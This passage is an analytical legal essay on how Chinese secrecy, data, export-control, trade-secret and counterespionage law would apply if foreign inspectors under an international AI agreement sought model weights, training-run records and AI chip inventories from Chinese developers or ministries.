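# Whether China would treat AI model weights, training records and chip inventories as state secrets or important data

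## What inspectors would ask for, and how Chinese law sorts sensitive information

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit or declare the training of such models and let others check their compliance. Inspectors would need information from company files, data centres and government registers. Before dealing with the technical questions, a Chinese developer would need to know whether Chinese law lets anyone show that information to a foreigner. No Chinese authority has publicly answered this for model weights, training records or lists of AI chips. An answer has to rest on legal texts, official conduct and inference, which are not equally reliable.

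In September 2026 the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in parallel statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in China that November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), however, neither government had announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start.

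### Weights, training-run records and chip inventories

Binding limits on training, unlike an exchange of views, would need verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, rates verification of many agreements as likely feasible even at short notice, given substantial political will and some participation by the monitored countries. Chinese law is relevant to that participation because most of the methods need information about at least one of model weights, training records and chip inventories.

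Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model and modify it. Under an agreement, inspectors would use the weights to check which model a developer has built and whether it is the one the developer declared.

Training-run records, also called compute logs, are what a developer's systems record about a training run: the chips used, the hours, the total computation, the data, the code, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). With these records, an agreement would check how much computation the run used. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. A rough total comes from a multiplication:

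total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed reached × seconds of running

In a hypothetical training run, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, operate at 40% of that speed for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), for a total of about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that left half the chips out of its declaration would halve the reported total, so an inspector has reason to want the underlying records as well.

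A chip inventory lists AI chips by type, number, owner and location. Inspectors under an agreement would use it to check how much computing capacity exists. Running for a full year at the same rate as in the declared run, the 10,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared run accounts for a quarter of that, so an inspector would ask what the chips did for the other nine months.

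*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits the task in much the same way. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing were what the developer claimed, and that nobody had made undeclared use of known data centres or kept other data centres hidden. Some of the methods it describes are fairly discreet. Chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and power meters in a data centre could help show whether the declared uses add up to the expected total.

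Other proposals would give inspectors more access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared sites. Its methods include in-person inspectors and reruns of declared workloads to confirm that the declarations are accurate. A rerun normally needs the code, the data and a starting checkpoint, so a state that guards its information would find it hard to accept. The commentary suggests that more sensitive facilities might have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. But where the available methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the draft requires the hardware to be off, with continual checks that it stays off. Under such a treaty, a government that withheld too much information on secrecy grounds would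 have to turn off the affected chips.

### Six legal categories

Chinese law divides sensitive information into separate categories, six of which matter for model weights, training records and chip inventories. Each has its own test, decision-maker and rule about foreigners.

| Category | What it covers | Governing law | Who decides | Consequence of disclosure abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | A matter bearing on national security and interests, classified by legal procedure and known for a set time only to a limited circle | Law on Guarding State Secrets (revised 2024) | State organs and units with classification authority; secrecy administrations where there is doubt or dispute | Unlawful outside the state's own rules for providing secrets to foreigners; disciplinary or criminal liability |
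| Work secret | Information of state organs and related units that is not a state secret but would cause some adverse effect if leaked | Article 64 of the same law, with separate management measures; Civil Servant Law | The organ or unit that produced or obtained the information | Disciplinary liability for officials; possible Counterespionage Law liability if national security is involved |
| Core data | The tier above important data, under the strictest data controls | Data Security Law (2021) | Central authorities and sector regulators | Heavy fines, loss of licences, prosecution in grave cases |
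| Important data | Data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked, altered or misused | Data Security Law, with rules on data exports | Sector and regional authorities, through catalogues | Export only after a government security assessment; fines and suspension of business for breaches |
| Export-controlled technology | Technology on China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or needs a licence | Foreign Trade Law, with regulations on technology imports and exports | Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | No export of prohibited technology; a licence first for restricted technology; administrative or criminal penalties for breaches |
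| Trade secret | Non-public commercial information that has value and that its holder takes steps to protect | Anti-Unfair Competition Law, with provisions in force since June 2026 | The holder in the first place; market regulators and courts in a dispute | Lawful with the holder's consent; otherwise orders to stop and fines of up to 5 million yuan |

The state-secret category is deliberately broad. The 2024 revision of the law kept the original definition, which covers a wide range of topics (Ross, *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, 2024). Article 13 lists science and technology among them, along with defence, foreign affairs and the national economy (text reproduced in Xinhua, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法*, 2024). AI could come under any of these, but information on a listed subject is a state secret only if an authorised body has classified it by legal procedure.

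The provision on work secrets is narrower. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets it as aimed at government agencies and related entities, not at the general public or businesses. On that reading, a private developer's training logs are not work secrets while they stay with the developer, but a ministry's register of the country's AI chips might well be.

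Data is classed as core or important according to the harm that its leak or misuse could do, and a technology falls under export control if it matches an entry in the export catalogue. Neither test requires anyone to have classified a document. The reliance on a catalogue makes the export category the easiest for the government to extend, and an October 2026 draft on exports is particularly relevant to model weights.

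### Trade secrets and the owner's consent

A trade secret is the only category in the table that a private owner can waive. The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's competition and consumer-protection agency, issued new provisions on trade secrets in February 2026, which took effect on 1 June. *営業秘密保護規定* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade-promotion agency, JETRO, gives the full text. Information qualifies if people in the field do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it, it has actual or potential commercial value, and the holder has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Article 5 lists data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that can qualify. The article also covers business information, such as management, financial and planning data.

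The provisions don't name any of the three objects, but all three fit fairly easily. Weights that a company keeps on access-controlled servers would count as data or as part of a program. The weights of Chinese models that anyone can download would fall outside this category because published information counts as publicly known, though the unpublished data and code behind those models may still fall within it.

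Training-run records have a fairly strong claim to trade-secret protection, because Article 7 recognises commercial value in interim results and data from failed experiments, which make up much of any developer's logs. A chip inventory would probably have to qualify as business information. An operator that had already told investors how many chips it runs would struggle to claim the total as secret, though it might still protect the breakdown by site.

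China's new trade secret rules protect the holder of a secret against people who obtain it without authorisation or beyond the terms of that authorisation, or who pass it on in breach of a duty of confidentiality. They do not forbid a firm to disclose what it owns, so a developer that opened its own logs to an inspector would not infringe them. Nor does an algorithm become a trade secret just because a Chinese firm wrote it. The headline of Euronews' *New trade secret rules* (2026), in which China declares its AI data to be "none of your business", therefore overstates what the rules do.

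But a training run can involve several holders. The provisions define a holder as the owner of a secret or anyone the owner has licensed or authorised to use it. A cloud company may own the details of the cluster on which the model trained, and a supplier may have licensed some of the data under a confidentiality clause. The developer can consent for itself, but that does not release it from its obligations to the other holders.

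Inspectors would also take on duties. Article 12 lets the holder of a secret demand confidentiality from people who learn it by taking part in activities such as testing or certification, and a treaty inspection seems similar enough to fall under the same rule. JETRO's text also extends liability to acts outside China that disrupt competition in the Chinese market and harm businesses there. Fines run from 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or from 1 million to 5 million in serious cases, including those that threaten national or public interests. Chinese regulators probably could not enforce any of this against the staff of a treaty body, because such staff usually have some form of immunity.

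Under an exception in Article 15, disclosing trade secrets to state organs and their staff in accordance with law is generally not an infringement if it serves to expose illegal acts or to protect national security or the public interest. "State organs" most naturally means Chinese ones. On that reading, a Chinese ministry with the legal power to collect training records could receive them without infringing anyone's trade secrets, while a foreign inspector would need the holders' consent for the same records.

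### Overlapping categories and company labels

Consent resolves only the trade-secret question. Under Article 28 of the 2026 provisions, the State Secrets Law governs the protection of commercial information that is also a state secret. The data and export rules also apply. For example, a company's unpublished weights are a trade secret because of the precautions it takes to protect them. If the export catalogue covers the weights, the company needs a licence before it sends them abroad. If a regulator regards them as important data, the company also needs a security assessment. If an authorised body has classified the project that produced them, the State Secrets Law applies regardless of what the company would prefer.

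Euronews reports that in May 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, an AI company founded in China. This suggests that agreements between companies will not bind the state where AI is concerned. Because the case involved an acquisition rather than an inspection, it is weak evidence about how officials would treat weights or logs.

Information outside every formal category can still be dangerous to hand over. Article 4 of the Counterespionage Law defines espionage to include the illegal provision of "state secrets, intelligence or any other document, data, material or article" related to national security, as translated in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). An unclassified training log could fall within those words if an official thought it touched on national security. The word "illegal" presumably leaves room for disclosures that the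 government has approved, so any inspected company has reason to want that approval in writing.

Aggregating or linking data can also turn them into a state secret, and Article 36 of the State Secrets Law requires special care with such data. One company's chip count may be harmless, but a national inventory with owners and locations could be more sensitive than any single entry in it.

A company's own label does not determine whether information is a state secret. Article 22 forbids state-secret markings on material that is not a state secret, so a developer cannot turn its weights into one by marking them. Treating the weights as trade secrets or leaving them unmarked does not make them safe to share either. If an organ or unit is unsure how to classify information, or the classification is disputed, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. In a leak investigation, the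 same administrations determine whether the information was a state secret and at what level. A company that relied on its own label may therefore learn the official view only after the disclosure.

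## State secrets: who can classify, and on what basis

The secrecy administrations that decide whether information is a state secret work from several texts besides the State Secrets Law. These texts determine who could classify a Chinese developer's weights, training records or chip lists, and how. The State Council's implementing regulations took effect on 1 September 2024. New classification provisions from the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, the central secrecy regulator, have been in force since 1 May 2025. The older *Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy* (2015) cover research and technology.

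### The definition and the levels

Article 2 of the law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, is designated through legal procedure, and is restricted to a limited group of people for a set time.

The threshold for bearing on security is low. The English translation of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) uses the phrase "a vital bearing", but the Chinese text published by Xinhua has no word for "vital". A frontier AI model would easily meet this element, as would much information that nobody treats as secret.

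The requirement of legal procedure narrows the category much more, because it excludes unclassified information however much harm a release might do. Officials must also limit who may know a secret to as few people as the work allows, naming individuals where possible. The 2025 provisions forbid classifying information that is already lawfully public or information when nobody can control who knows it, which should exclude weights that anyone can download.

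Article 13's list of subjects includes major decisions on state affairs, defence, foreign affairs, the economy, social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation. The national secrecy administration can add others. The list is partly circular, since the science entry covers "secret matters" in science and technology without explaining which matters those are. A harm test narrows it somewhat, because a leak must be one that could damage China's security or interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. The subject list and the definition are the same in the 2010 and 2024 texts, which NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature, presents side by side.

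The foreign-affairs entry also covers secrets that China has promised other countries it will keep. If an AI agreement included a confidentiality clause, the State Secrets Law could therefore cover information that China receives about foreign developers.

The law has three levels of secrecy, which differ in the harm a leak would do, the usual maximum term and the bodies that can apply them.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | Who can classify a new matter |
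|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial organs, and units they authorise |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus the organs of larger cities and units they authorise |
| Confidential (秘密) | Harm of any lesser degree | 10 years | As for the secret level |

Police and state security organs have their own classification powers within their field of work. If nobody has marked a secrecy period on a state secret or given written notice of one, the maximum period for its classification level generally applies.

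Even a ten-year secrecy period would probably outlast an inspector's interest in any one model. But organs must review their secrets every year and declassify those that no longer need protection. Formally publishing a matter that an organ kept secret while handling it also declassifies it. If a ministry published the national total of AI chips, for example, the total would no longer be secret, but the figures for each site might still be.

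### Secrecy catalogs

Under the 2025 provisions, officials are supposed to classify, reclassify and declassify information using the secrecy catalog for their sector, not directly from Article 13. The national secrecy administration writes the catalogs, alone or with the central body in charge of the sector, except for the military catalogs, which the Central Military Commission writes.

A catalog describes the sector's secrets broadly in a general text and lists specific matters in a table. The table gives each matter's name, classification level, secrecy period, who may know it, and the tier of organisation at which it arises. A hypothetical entry for AI might cover the training methods of models built under a particular national programme. It might classify them as confidential for up to ten years, give access to project staff and the programme office, and list central ministries and the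 units they authorise as the organisations where the matter arises.

Once an entry in the table applies, the classifier must use the level it gives and can set a term shorter than the maximum but not longer. If the matter arises at a tier that the table does not mention, a superior body must decide. Each organ or unit with classification authority must also draw up a list of the secrets it produces, identifying the department or post where each one arises, and file it with the secrecy administration. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) counts this list among the highlights of the implementing regulations.

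Outsiders can see very little of the rules and catalogs that define state secrets. The authorities only have to publish catalogs "within the relevant scope", which in practice can mean to the officials and units that use them, and a catalog whose contents are secret is itself classified. Some sector rules are public, such as the agriculture ministry's rules on agricultural technology secrets, which include a chapter on the scope and levels of such secrets. The science and technology catalog, which the secrecy administration writes with the science ministry, does not appear to be public.

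The law, the implementing regulations, the 2025 provisions and the 2015 regulation do not name AI, algorithms or computing capacity as a classified subject. This is only weak evidence that AI is unclassified, because these texts leave specific technologies to the catalogs. An unpublished catalog could already name AI, or the authorities could add it later, since the law requires them to adjust the catalogs as circumstances change.

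### Original and derivative classification

Original classification applies to a new matter that a catalog lists. Derivative classification applies to what an organ or unit produces while carrying out work that is already classified. For example, a ministry makes an original classification when it classifies the plan for a computing system. If a contractor then turns the plan into a detailed design, the design gets its level, term and circle from the plan.

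The implementing regulations prescribe derivative classification in four situations: the new material is identical to an existing secret; it contains one of the secret's "secret points" (the specific parts that need protection); it summarises, compiles or elaborates the secret; or the original classifier has set explicit classification requirements for anyone who uses the secret. The 2025 provisions add that material should not be classified derivatively if it does not summarise, compile or elaborate the content of the classified matter. A company with a classified contract would therefore not have to classify everything it produced during the contract.

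Derivative classification needs no special authority. A private company working on a classified project would have to classify its own output, even if it had no power to classify anything new.

### Authority and its limits

A unit outside the government needs a delegation to make original classification decisions. The 2025 provisions let an authorised organ delegate to units that regularly produce catalogued secrets, defined as an average of at least six new secrets a year over the past three years. An organ can also delegate specific matters to a unit that does classified work for it. The delegation must be in writing and specify the levels and matters it covers. It generally lasts no more than five years, and the recipient cannot delegate it further.

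Ross considers delegation one of the most troubling parts of the 2024 law. Article 17 lets secrecy administrations give classification authority to other units in "special circumstances", which he thinks leaves businesses unsure whether a given item is secret. The 2025 provisions, issued after he wrote, partly address this concern. They allow delegation where a unit has no superior body or no clear supervising ministry, or where its secrets span several sectors. But they also allow it wherever the secrecy administration thinks it necessary. A private AI laboratory has no superior body and may well work across sectors, so it would qualify quite easily.

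Within an authorised unit, the person handling a matter proposes its classification level, how long it should stay secret and who may know it. A designated classification officer, by default the head of the unit, must approve the proposal. The written record must identify the proposer, the approver and the basis for the decision. The unit then marks the document or device or, if it can't or shouldn't do so, notifies everyone allowed to know the secret in writing.

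Classification must also be "minimal and precise". The 2014 interim provisions already contained this principle, so its reappearance is little evidence that policy has recently loosened. A more concrete safeguard is that officials should mark the secret points in classified research projects where they can identify them. If only a few training settings were secret, the rest of a training log could in principle stay unclassified, although the document as a whole would take the level of its most highly classified point.

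Article 29 of the 2025 provisions forbids classifying commercial secrets, work secrets or private personal information as state secrets. A plausible reading is that commercial value alone is not a reason to classify, and that a matter needs its own basis in the secrecy rules. The article probably does not mean that a company's unpublished weights can never be state secrets, because the 2026 trade-secret provisions expressly provide for commercial information that is also a state secret.

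Officials face discipline for classifying too much as well as too little. But an official who wrongly leaves something unclassified may also be held responsible for a leak, so officials probably lean towards classifying in doubtful cases.

### When a matter is unclear or disputed

If a catalog lists a matter but the unit holding it lacks the authority to classify it, the unit must protect the matter at once and refer it to its superior. A unit with no superior must refer the matter to the competent ministry or a secrecy administration.

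A matter can also become a state secret without appearing in any catalog. Under Article 25 of the implementing regulations, a unit with an uncatalogued matter that meets the law's criteria must propose a level, protect the material at that level and report it within 10 working days. The secrecy administration then has 10 working days to decide. Proposed top secrets and anything from central state organs go to the national administration, and the rest go to the provincial one.

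Inspectors could therefore be denied a doubtful file for about four weeks before anyone had decided whether it was secret. Disputes over an existing classification could take longer, because the objecting unit goes first to the body that classified the material and then to the secrecy administration. In the meantime, everyone must protect the material at the highest level that any party has proposed.

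The 2025 provisions have a separate rule for data that become sensitive when combined. If combined data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the law's criteria, but no catalog covers them, the unit must protect them and refer them to the central body in charge of the sector. The provisions give no figures for precision or scale. A national register of AI chips could fall under this rule.

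### Science and technology secrets

The 2015 regulation has its own harm test, which is easier to apply to AI than the general one. A technological matter that bears on national security and interests should be a state secret if its release could weaken defence or public security, make Chinese science and technology less competitive internationally, hold back long-term economic and social development, or damage China's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

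Competitiveness is the most important of these for AI. An official could argue, without mentioning weapons, that China would lose a technological advantage by handing a leading model's weights to a foreign government. The argument would be much weaker for a chip inventory, which contains no technique a competitor could copy, though someone might still argue that it revealed a weakness.

The regulation also bars officials from classifying anything that is already public in China or abroad, is known to a group of people that is hard to control, or has no international competitiveness and no connection with defence or public security. In principle, technology should not be top secret unless a leak would do especially serious damage. Officials should also declassify a secret early if it has spread too far to be contained. A method that several laboratories had discovered independently might therefore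 be a poor candidate for classification, even if one of them had never published it.

Article 19 lists the kinds of content that usually form the core of a technology secret, including key know-how, parameters and processes. "Parameters" here almost certainly means technical settings, such as the temperature of an industrial process, because the text dates from 2015 and never mentions AI. The Chinese word, 参数, is also the usual word for the numbers in an AI model. But the article describes what to protect within a secret that someone is classifying, so it does not make every parameter secret.

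A standard for grading scientific and technical reports, available from the science ministry, is also evidence against treating all valuable know-how as a state secret. It has a "restricted" grade, between open reports and the three levels of state secret, for reports whose technical content involves know-how or sensitive information. The Chinese research system can therefore limit a report's circulation without classifying it.

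The 2015 regulation mostly calls for classification at set stages of state-managed research, such as drawing up a programme, approving a project or accepting its results. It also requires a unit without classification authority to protect any matter that needs classifying and to apply for classification to a superior body, failing that to the competent ministry, and failing that to the provincial science department. An individual inventor whose finished work meets the harm test is also supposed to apply, once an evaluation has confirmed that the work is mature and reliable.

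### Is a private laboratory's work a state secret?

Suppose a private Chinese laboratory has trained a frontier model with its own money and kept the weights unpublished. The argument that the weights are a state secret would go like this:

1. The weights match an entry in a secrecy catalog.
2. The laboratory is a unit that handles state secrets, or the weights come from a classified task.
3. Someone with the authority to classify the weights has done so.

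C: Therefore, the weights are a state secret.

Outsiders cannot check whether a catalog has a matching entry. The competitiveness test makes an entry plausible but does not show that one exists. Classification does not depend on an entry, because a secrecy administration can classify uncatalogued matters under Article 25 of the regulations.

Everyone in China, including the laboratory, has a duty to keep state secrets. The duties to classify and manage them fall on "organs and units", which Article 7 defines as state organs and units involved with state secrets. Article 8, on secrecy staff, uses the same term, so a company with no state secrets should fall outside it. Ross is right that private ownership gives no exemption, but he reads Article 8 too broadly, as obliging every organisation to set up secrecy staff whether or not it is likely to have access to secrets.

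A laboratory doing classified work for the state would normally know it. The implementing regulations require such a company to have existed in China for at least a year and to have suitable premises and secrecy rules. Staff on the work must generally be Chinese nationals, and the state body must sign a secrecy agreement with the company. Companies that make weapons or integrate classified information systems also need a formal secrecy qualification. For classified research projects, the 2015 regulation requires signed undertakings at every level, from the body that commissions the project to the individual researchers. A laboratory with none of these documents is probably not carrying out a classified task.

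The status premise is still weaker protection than it seems. No text sets a separate test for when a unit counts as "involved" with state secrets. If an authority classified a private laboratory's model, the laboratory would then be handling a state secret and would arguably become such a unit. The rule for individual inventors suggests the same, because under it a result can become secret even if its creator had no earlier connection with classified work.

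For an ordinary laboratory, the argument for state-secret status is weakest on classification itself. The laboratory probably has no authority to classify anything new. A ministry has that authority, but the 2025 provisions define original classification as an organ or unit classifying secrets it produces itself, so they give a ministry no obvious power to classify a private company's weights on its own initiative.

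There are ways around this. The laboratory could apply for classification, or an authority could make it a contractor on a classified project. A supervising ministry can also intervene directly when a "lower-level" unit has classified improperly, although it is doubtful that a private company counts as one. The national secrecy administration could try to use its power under Article 13 to determine other secret matters. Because frontier AI is so important, the decision might also come from the Communist Party's central secrecy leadership, which Ross notes directs the whole system. If the leadership were determined to classify the material, it would probably find a suitable procedure.

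All these routes should leave a record, and the people holding the information should see a marking or receive written notice. If a laboratory has no classified task, marking or notice, the most reasonable inference is that its weights, training records and its own chip list are not currently state secrets.

### Classification after the event

The main objection is that a laboratory can't rely on the absence of a marking, because officials may wait until something has reached a foreigner before deciding that it was secret. Ross argues that the vague definition leaves the government discretion over whom to prosecute. The government can exercise that discretion through Article 53 of the law, which lets investigators in a suspected leak case request an appraisal from a secrecy administration. The administration has 30 days, which it can extend by another 30, not counting time spent consulting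 experts.

The body that gives the appraisal also helps to write the catalogs and decides unclear matters. Neither the law nor the regulations provide for an appeal against its finding. The power isn't new, since the 2010 law has almost the same wording, according to NPC Observer's comparison.

In the best-known case, a Beijing court in 2010 sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells to IHS, an American energy consultancy. His supporters maintained that officials had classified the data only after the sale. If so, treating unmarked technical data as safe is a serious risk. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because it predates all the texts now in force and the wells belonged to a state oil company, which is much more likely to hold state secrets than a private laboratory.

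Under the current procedural rules, units must classify a secret when it arises, and the implementing regulations require appraisals to follow secrecy law and the catalogs. An appraiser who followed these rules would look for a catalog entry and a record of classification. If nobody had followed any procedure to classify the information, calling it a state secret would be hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 2.

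This reply is sound but limited, because no text requires a marking or a record before an appraiser can find that material is a state secret. The rules also punish officials for failing to classify what they should have classified, so the drafters clearly expected some material to be missed. An appraiser could treat such material as a state secret even though it was never formally classified.

The risk therefore depends a good deal on the catalogs. If an entry covers the information, the laboratory holding it already had a duty to protect it and refer it to a higher authority, though it may never have seen the entry. A later finding that the information was secret would be fairly easy to defend. If no entry covers the information, the appraiser would have to read the text much more broadly to find it secret. Even a finding that the information is not secret might not end the case, because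 the regulations let the same administrations appraise whether it is "intelligence", which the regulations do not define.

A laboratory facing an inspection would want a ruling in advance on whether its information is secret. Article 25 of the law lets organs and units refer doubtful cases to the secrecy administrations, but a company that has never handled state secrets has no express right to ask for confirmation that its information is not secret. If the Chinese government wanted an agreement to work, it could have the national secrecy administration issue that confirmation in writing before any inspector arrived.

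## Work secrets and other protected information that is not classified

Chinese law protects some unclassified information as work secrets, and the Counterespionage Law covers a broader category of material related to national security. These rules might still bar an inspector from seeing a file even after a written ruling that it contains no state secrets.

### What Article 64 covers

Article 64 of the 2024 State Secrets Law, a supplementary provision, covers matters that organs and units produce or obtain while performing their functions and that are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects" if they leaked. Organs and units must protect these matters under management measures to be issued separately.

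This is a much lower bar than the one for state secrets. The article has no levels, no maximum term and no catalog, and it doesn't specify how serious the adverse effects must be or who must suffer them. An earlier draft, which appears beside the final text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), covered information whose leak would hinder an organ's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. It also required the organ to designate such information as a work secret. The final article omits both the list of harms and the designation step, so a department has more room to decide what counts, unless the management measures restore those limits.

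The duty applies to the same "organs and units" as the rest of the law, so it does not cover a private AI laboratory with no state secrets. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats companies with access to state secrets as bound in the same way as government agencies. If that is right, a laboratory with a classified contract could have work secrets of its own. But the article's phrase "performing their functions" is an odd description of a company's ordinary business, so the article probably would not cover models that the laboratory trained for its own customers.

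Article 64 has no penalty of its own. The specific violations listed in Article 57 all concern state secrets or the systems and devices that hold them. The list ends with a catch-all for other breaches of the law, which could include a failure to protect work secrets, though Article 57 does not mention them. Punishment for leaking a work secret would fit more naturally under another law.

### Older rules on work secrets

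For officials, that other law is usually the Civil Servant Law. As Geopolitechs points out, the 2005 version already required civil servants to keep both work secrets and state secrets (Article 12) and made it a breach of discipline to disclose either (Article 53). The 2024 law thus adopted a term that officials had worked with for nearly twenty years.

Public institutions outside the government have also used the "work secret" label. Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University's secrecy rules (2012) protect the university's own work secrets, also called "internal matters", which can arise in teaching, research or administration. Staff may not circulate them without approval. These are one university's old rules, but they show that a public institution can apply the label to research. A state university that trained a model might treat its training logs as work secrets, though a private company's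 logs would fall outside the category.

Private citizens and companies have a narrower duty under Article 8 of the 2023 Counterespionage Law, which requires them to keep confidential any work secrets they know about counterespionage. For example, if state security officers questioned a laboratory's staff about a suspected leak, the laboratory might not be free to tell an inspector what the officers asked.

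### The 2023 rules on overseas listings

Companies are most likely to have to deal with work secrets when they sell shares abroad. The securities regulator, the finance ministry and the national secrecy and archives administrations revised the secrecy rules for overseas listings in February 2023, effective 31 March, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023).

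Under Article 3, a Chinese company needs government approval before it gives files involving state secrets or the work secrets of state organs to an overseas regulator, a securities firm or another outside party. The company must also file the approval with the secrecy administration at the same level of government. In doubtful cases, the secrecy administration decides whether something is a state secret, and the government department responsible for the subject decides whether it is a work secret.

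The 2022 draft of the listing rules referred to the work secrets of "organs and units", but the final text refers only to those of "state organs" (Han Kun Law Offices, *境外上市监管*, 2023). Under these rules, a company has no work secrets of its own, but it may hold a ministry's work secrets and need permission to pass them on.

Article 4 also covers a vaguer group of other documents and materials whose leak would harm national security or the public interest. Before sharing these, a company must "strictly" follow the procedures in the relevant state rules, which the article does not name.

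Under Article 11, foreign regulators must go through a cross-border cooperation mechanism to conduct inspections or investigations connected with a listing. Companies need the consent of the Chinese securities regulator or another competent authority before they cooperate or hand over documents. The draft required them only to report to the authorities first.

These rules apply to share sales, so they would not directly govern an AI inspection. But they are useful evidence of what Chinese regulators might want, because they already cover foreign officials' requests to private companies for unclassified files. Regulators would probably also want a treaty inspectorate to go through an official channel and wait for consent.

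### Who is bound, and how much gets labelled

Geopolitechs interprets Article 64 as a rule for government bodies, not businesses. It compares work secrets to "controlled unclassified information" in the United States, a label for government information that is sensitive but not classified. It describes the vague wording as a normal Chinese drafting technique that leaves the details to later rules.

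A committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, reported on 26 February 2024 that work secrets were widespread in practice and needed regulating. The next day, some legislators objected that work secrets were not state secrets and needed their own rules. The committee then added the sentence promising separate measures to the draft state secrets law, which passed that day. The legislators evidently did not want the whole state secrets regime to apply to unclassified government information.

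Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, called the article "the most problematic" in the revised law. He told NBC Chicago there was a risk that "individual departments will overzealously identify matters as 'work secrets'", which would limit what the public could know and expose people to liability. He did not think the law as a whole was a radical change and described many of its revisions as updates for new technology and style.

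Daum's worry is compatible with the narrower reading, because officials may apply the label to far too much even if only they have to keep work secrets. Geopolitechs itself concedes that Article 64 creates a more ambiguous area and that businesses may find it harder to get information from the government through normal channels.

The incentives also support Daum's view. Officials who wrongly classify something as a state secret can be disciplined if the consequences are serious, but the law has no specific penalty for labelling too much as a work secret. Officials do risk discipline if they leak a work secret. Over-labelling is the more important problem for an inspectorate that needs government records.

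### The missing measures and Henan's rules

The measures that Article 64 calls for could settle much of this, but no national version appears to be public. They may not have been issued, or they may circulate only among officials. Henan province's secrecy rules, *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since 1 February 2026, are consistent with either possibility because they require organs and units to protect work secrets according to "relevant state provisions" without naming any.

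Henan's Article 35 repeats the national definition and requires protective measures such as technical safeguards and self-monitoring. If a declassified state secret still meets the test for a work secret, the article requires the organ or unit to designate it as one and bars publication without the consent of whoever originally classified it. Any publication then requires a secrecy review.

In Henan, therefore, declassified information does not necessarily become available. If a provincial department had classified the locations of a group of data centres for ten years, the list could become a work secret when the term ended, and the article sets no limit on how long it could remain one. The rule covers only Henan, and it is not clear whether other provinces or the unpublished national measures have a similar rule.

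### One chip count in three files

A number's legal status can depend on who holds it. Suppose a private company lists 10,000 AI chips in its asset register. A ministry surveying computing capacity asks for the figure, and the company sends it in a survey return. A regulator later files a copy of the return with electricity records and its own officials' estimate that the company actually has 12,000 chips.

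| Copy | How the holder got the information | Could it be a work secret? | Whose permission an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's asset register | The company counted its own chips | Almost certainly not, if the company handles no state secrets | The company's, subject to other laws |
| Ministry's survey return | The ministry obtained it while performing its functions | Yes, if a leak would cause some adverse effect | Probably the ministry's |
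| Regulator's file | The regulator obtained the return and produced the estimate | Yes, and the estimate has the stronger claim | Probably the regulator's, and perhaps the ministry's too |

The company's own copy might be a trade secret, but the company could waive that protection itself.

The better view is that the company could still show an inspector its register, even if the figure of 10,000 is a work secret at the ministry. Article 64 places the duty of protection on the organs and units that produce or obtain the information in their work, and the company did not get the figure that way. An official might object that Article 64 protects "matters", not documents, so a figure that is a work secret at the ministry must also be one in the company's register. But any company would then lose control of its own business figures as soon as it reported them to the government.

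The company would have to be more careful with its copy of the survey return. The ministry's questions, instructions and covering letter came from a state organ and could be work secrets even if the company's answers were not. If the ministry had sent back a table comparing the company with its competitors, that table would be a much more obvious candidate for a work secret.

An inspectorate might well prefer to start with government records, since one national register is easier to check than the books of every data-centre operator. But this is where it would run into work secrets, probably before any question of state secrets came up. A ministry would not need a catalog entry or classification authority to treat its register as a work secret. It would only need to think that a leak might have some adverse effect, and a list of where the country's AI chips are would pass that test easily.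 (A detailed enough register might be a state secret as well, under the rules on combined data.)

Inspectors could mostly avoid the problem of work secrets by relying on company registers, but a company that wanted to hide chips could leave them out of its register. The regulator's file in the example is useful to an inspector because it contains an independent estimate, which is also the information most likely to be a work secret.

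The Chinese government could reduce the difficulty fairly easily by instructing ministries in advance which figures to give inspectors. Article 4 of the State Secrets Law, in the text published by Xinhua, also requires the publication of matters that laws or administrative regulations make public. If the State Council issued a regulation requiring publication of the national chip total, a ministry could hardly keep treating that total as a work secret, though it might still withhold the figures for each site.

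### Documents without a mark

The Counterespionage Law goes further than the rules on work secrets because it protects information whether or not a state organ produced or obtained it. Since the 2023 revision, Article 4 has covered any material related to national security and interests, in addition to state secrets and intelligence. It applies to foreign organisations or individuals who steal, pry into, buy or illegally provide any of this, and to people in China who do so in collusion with them.

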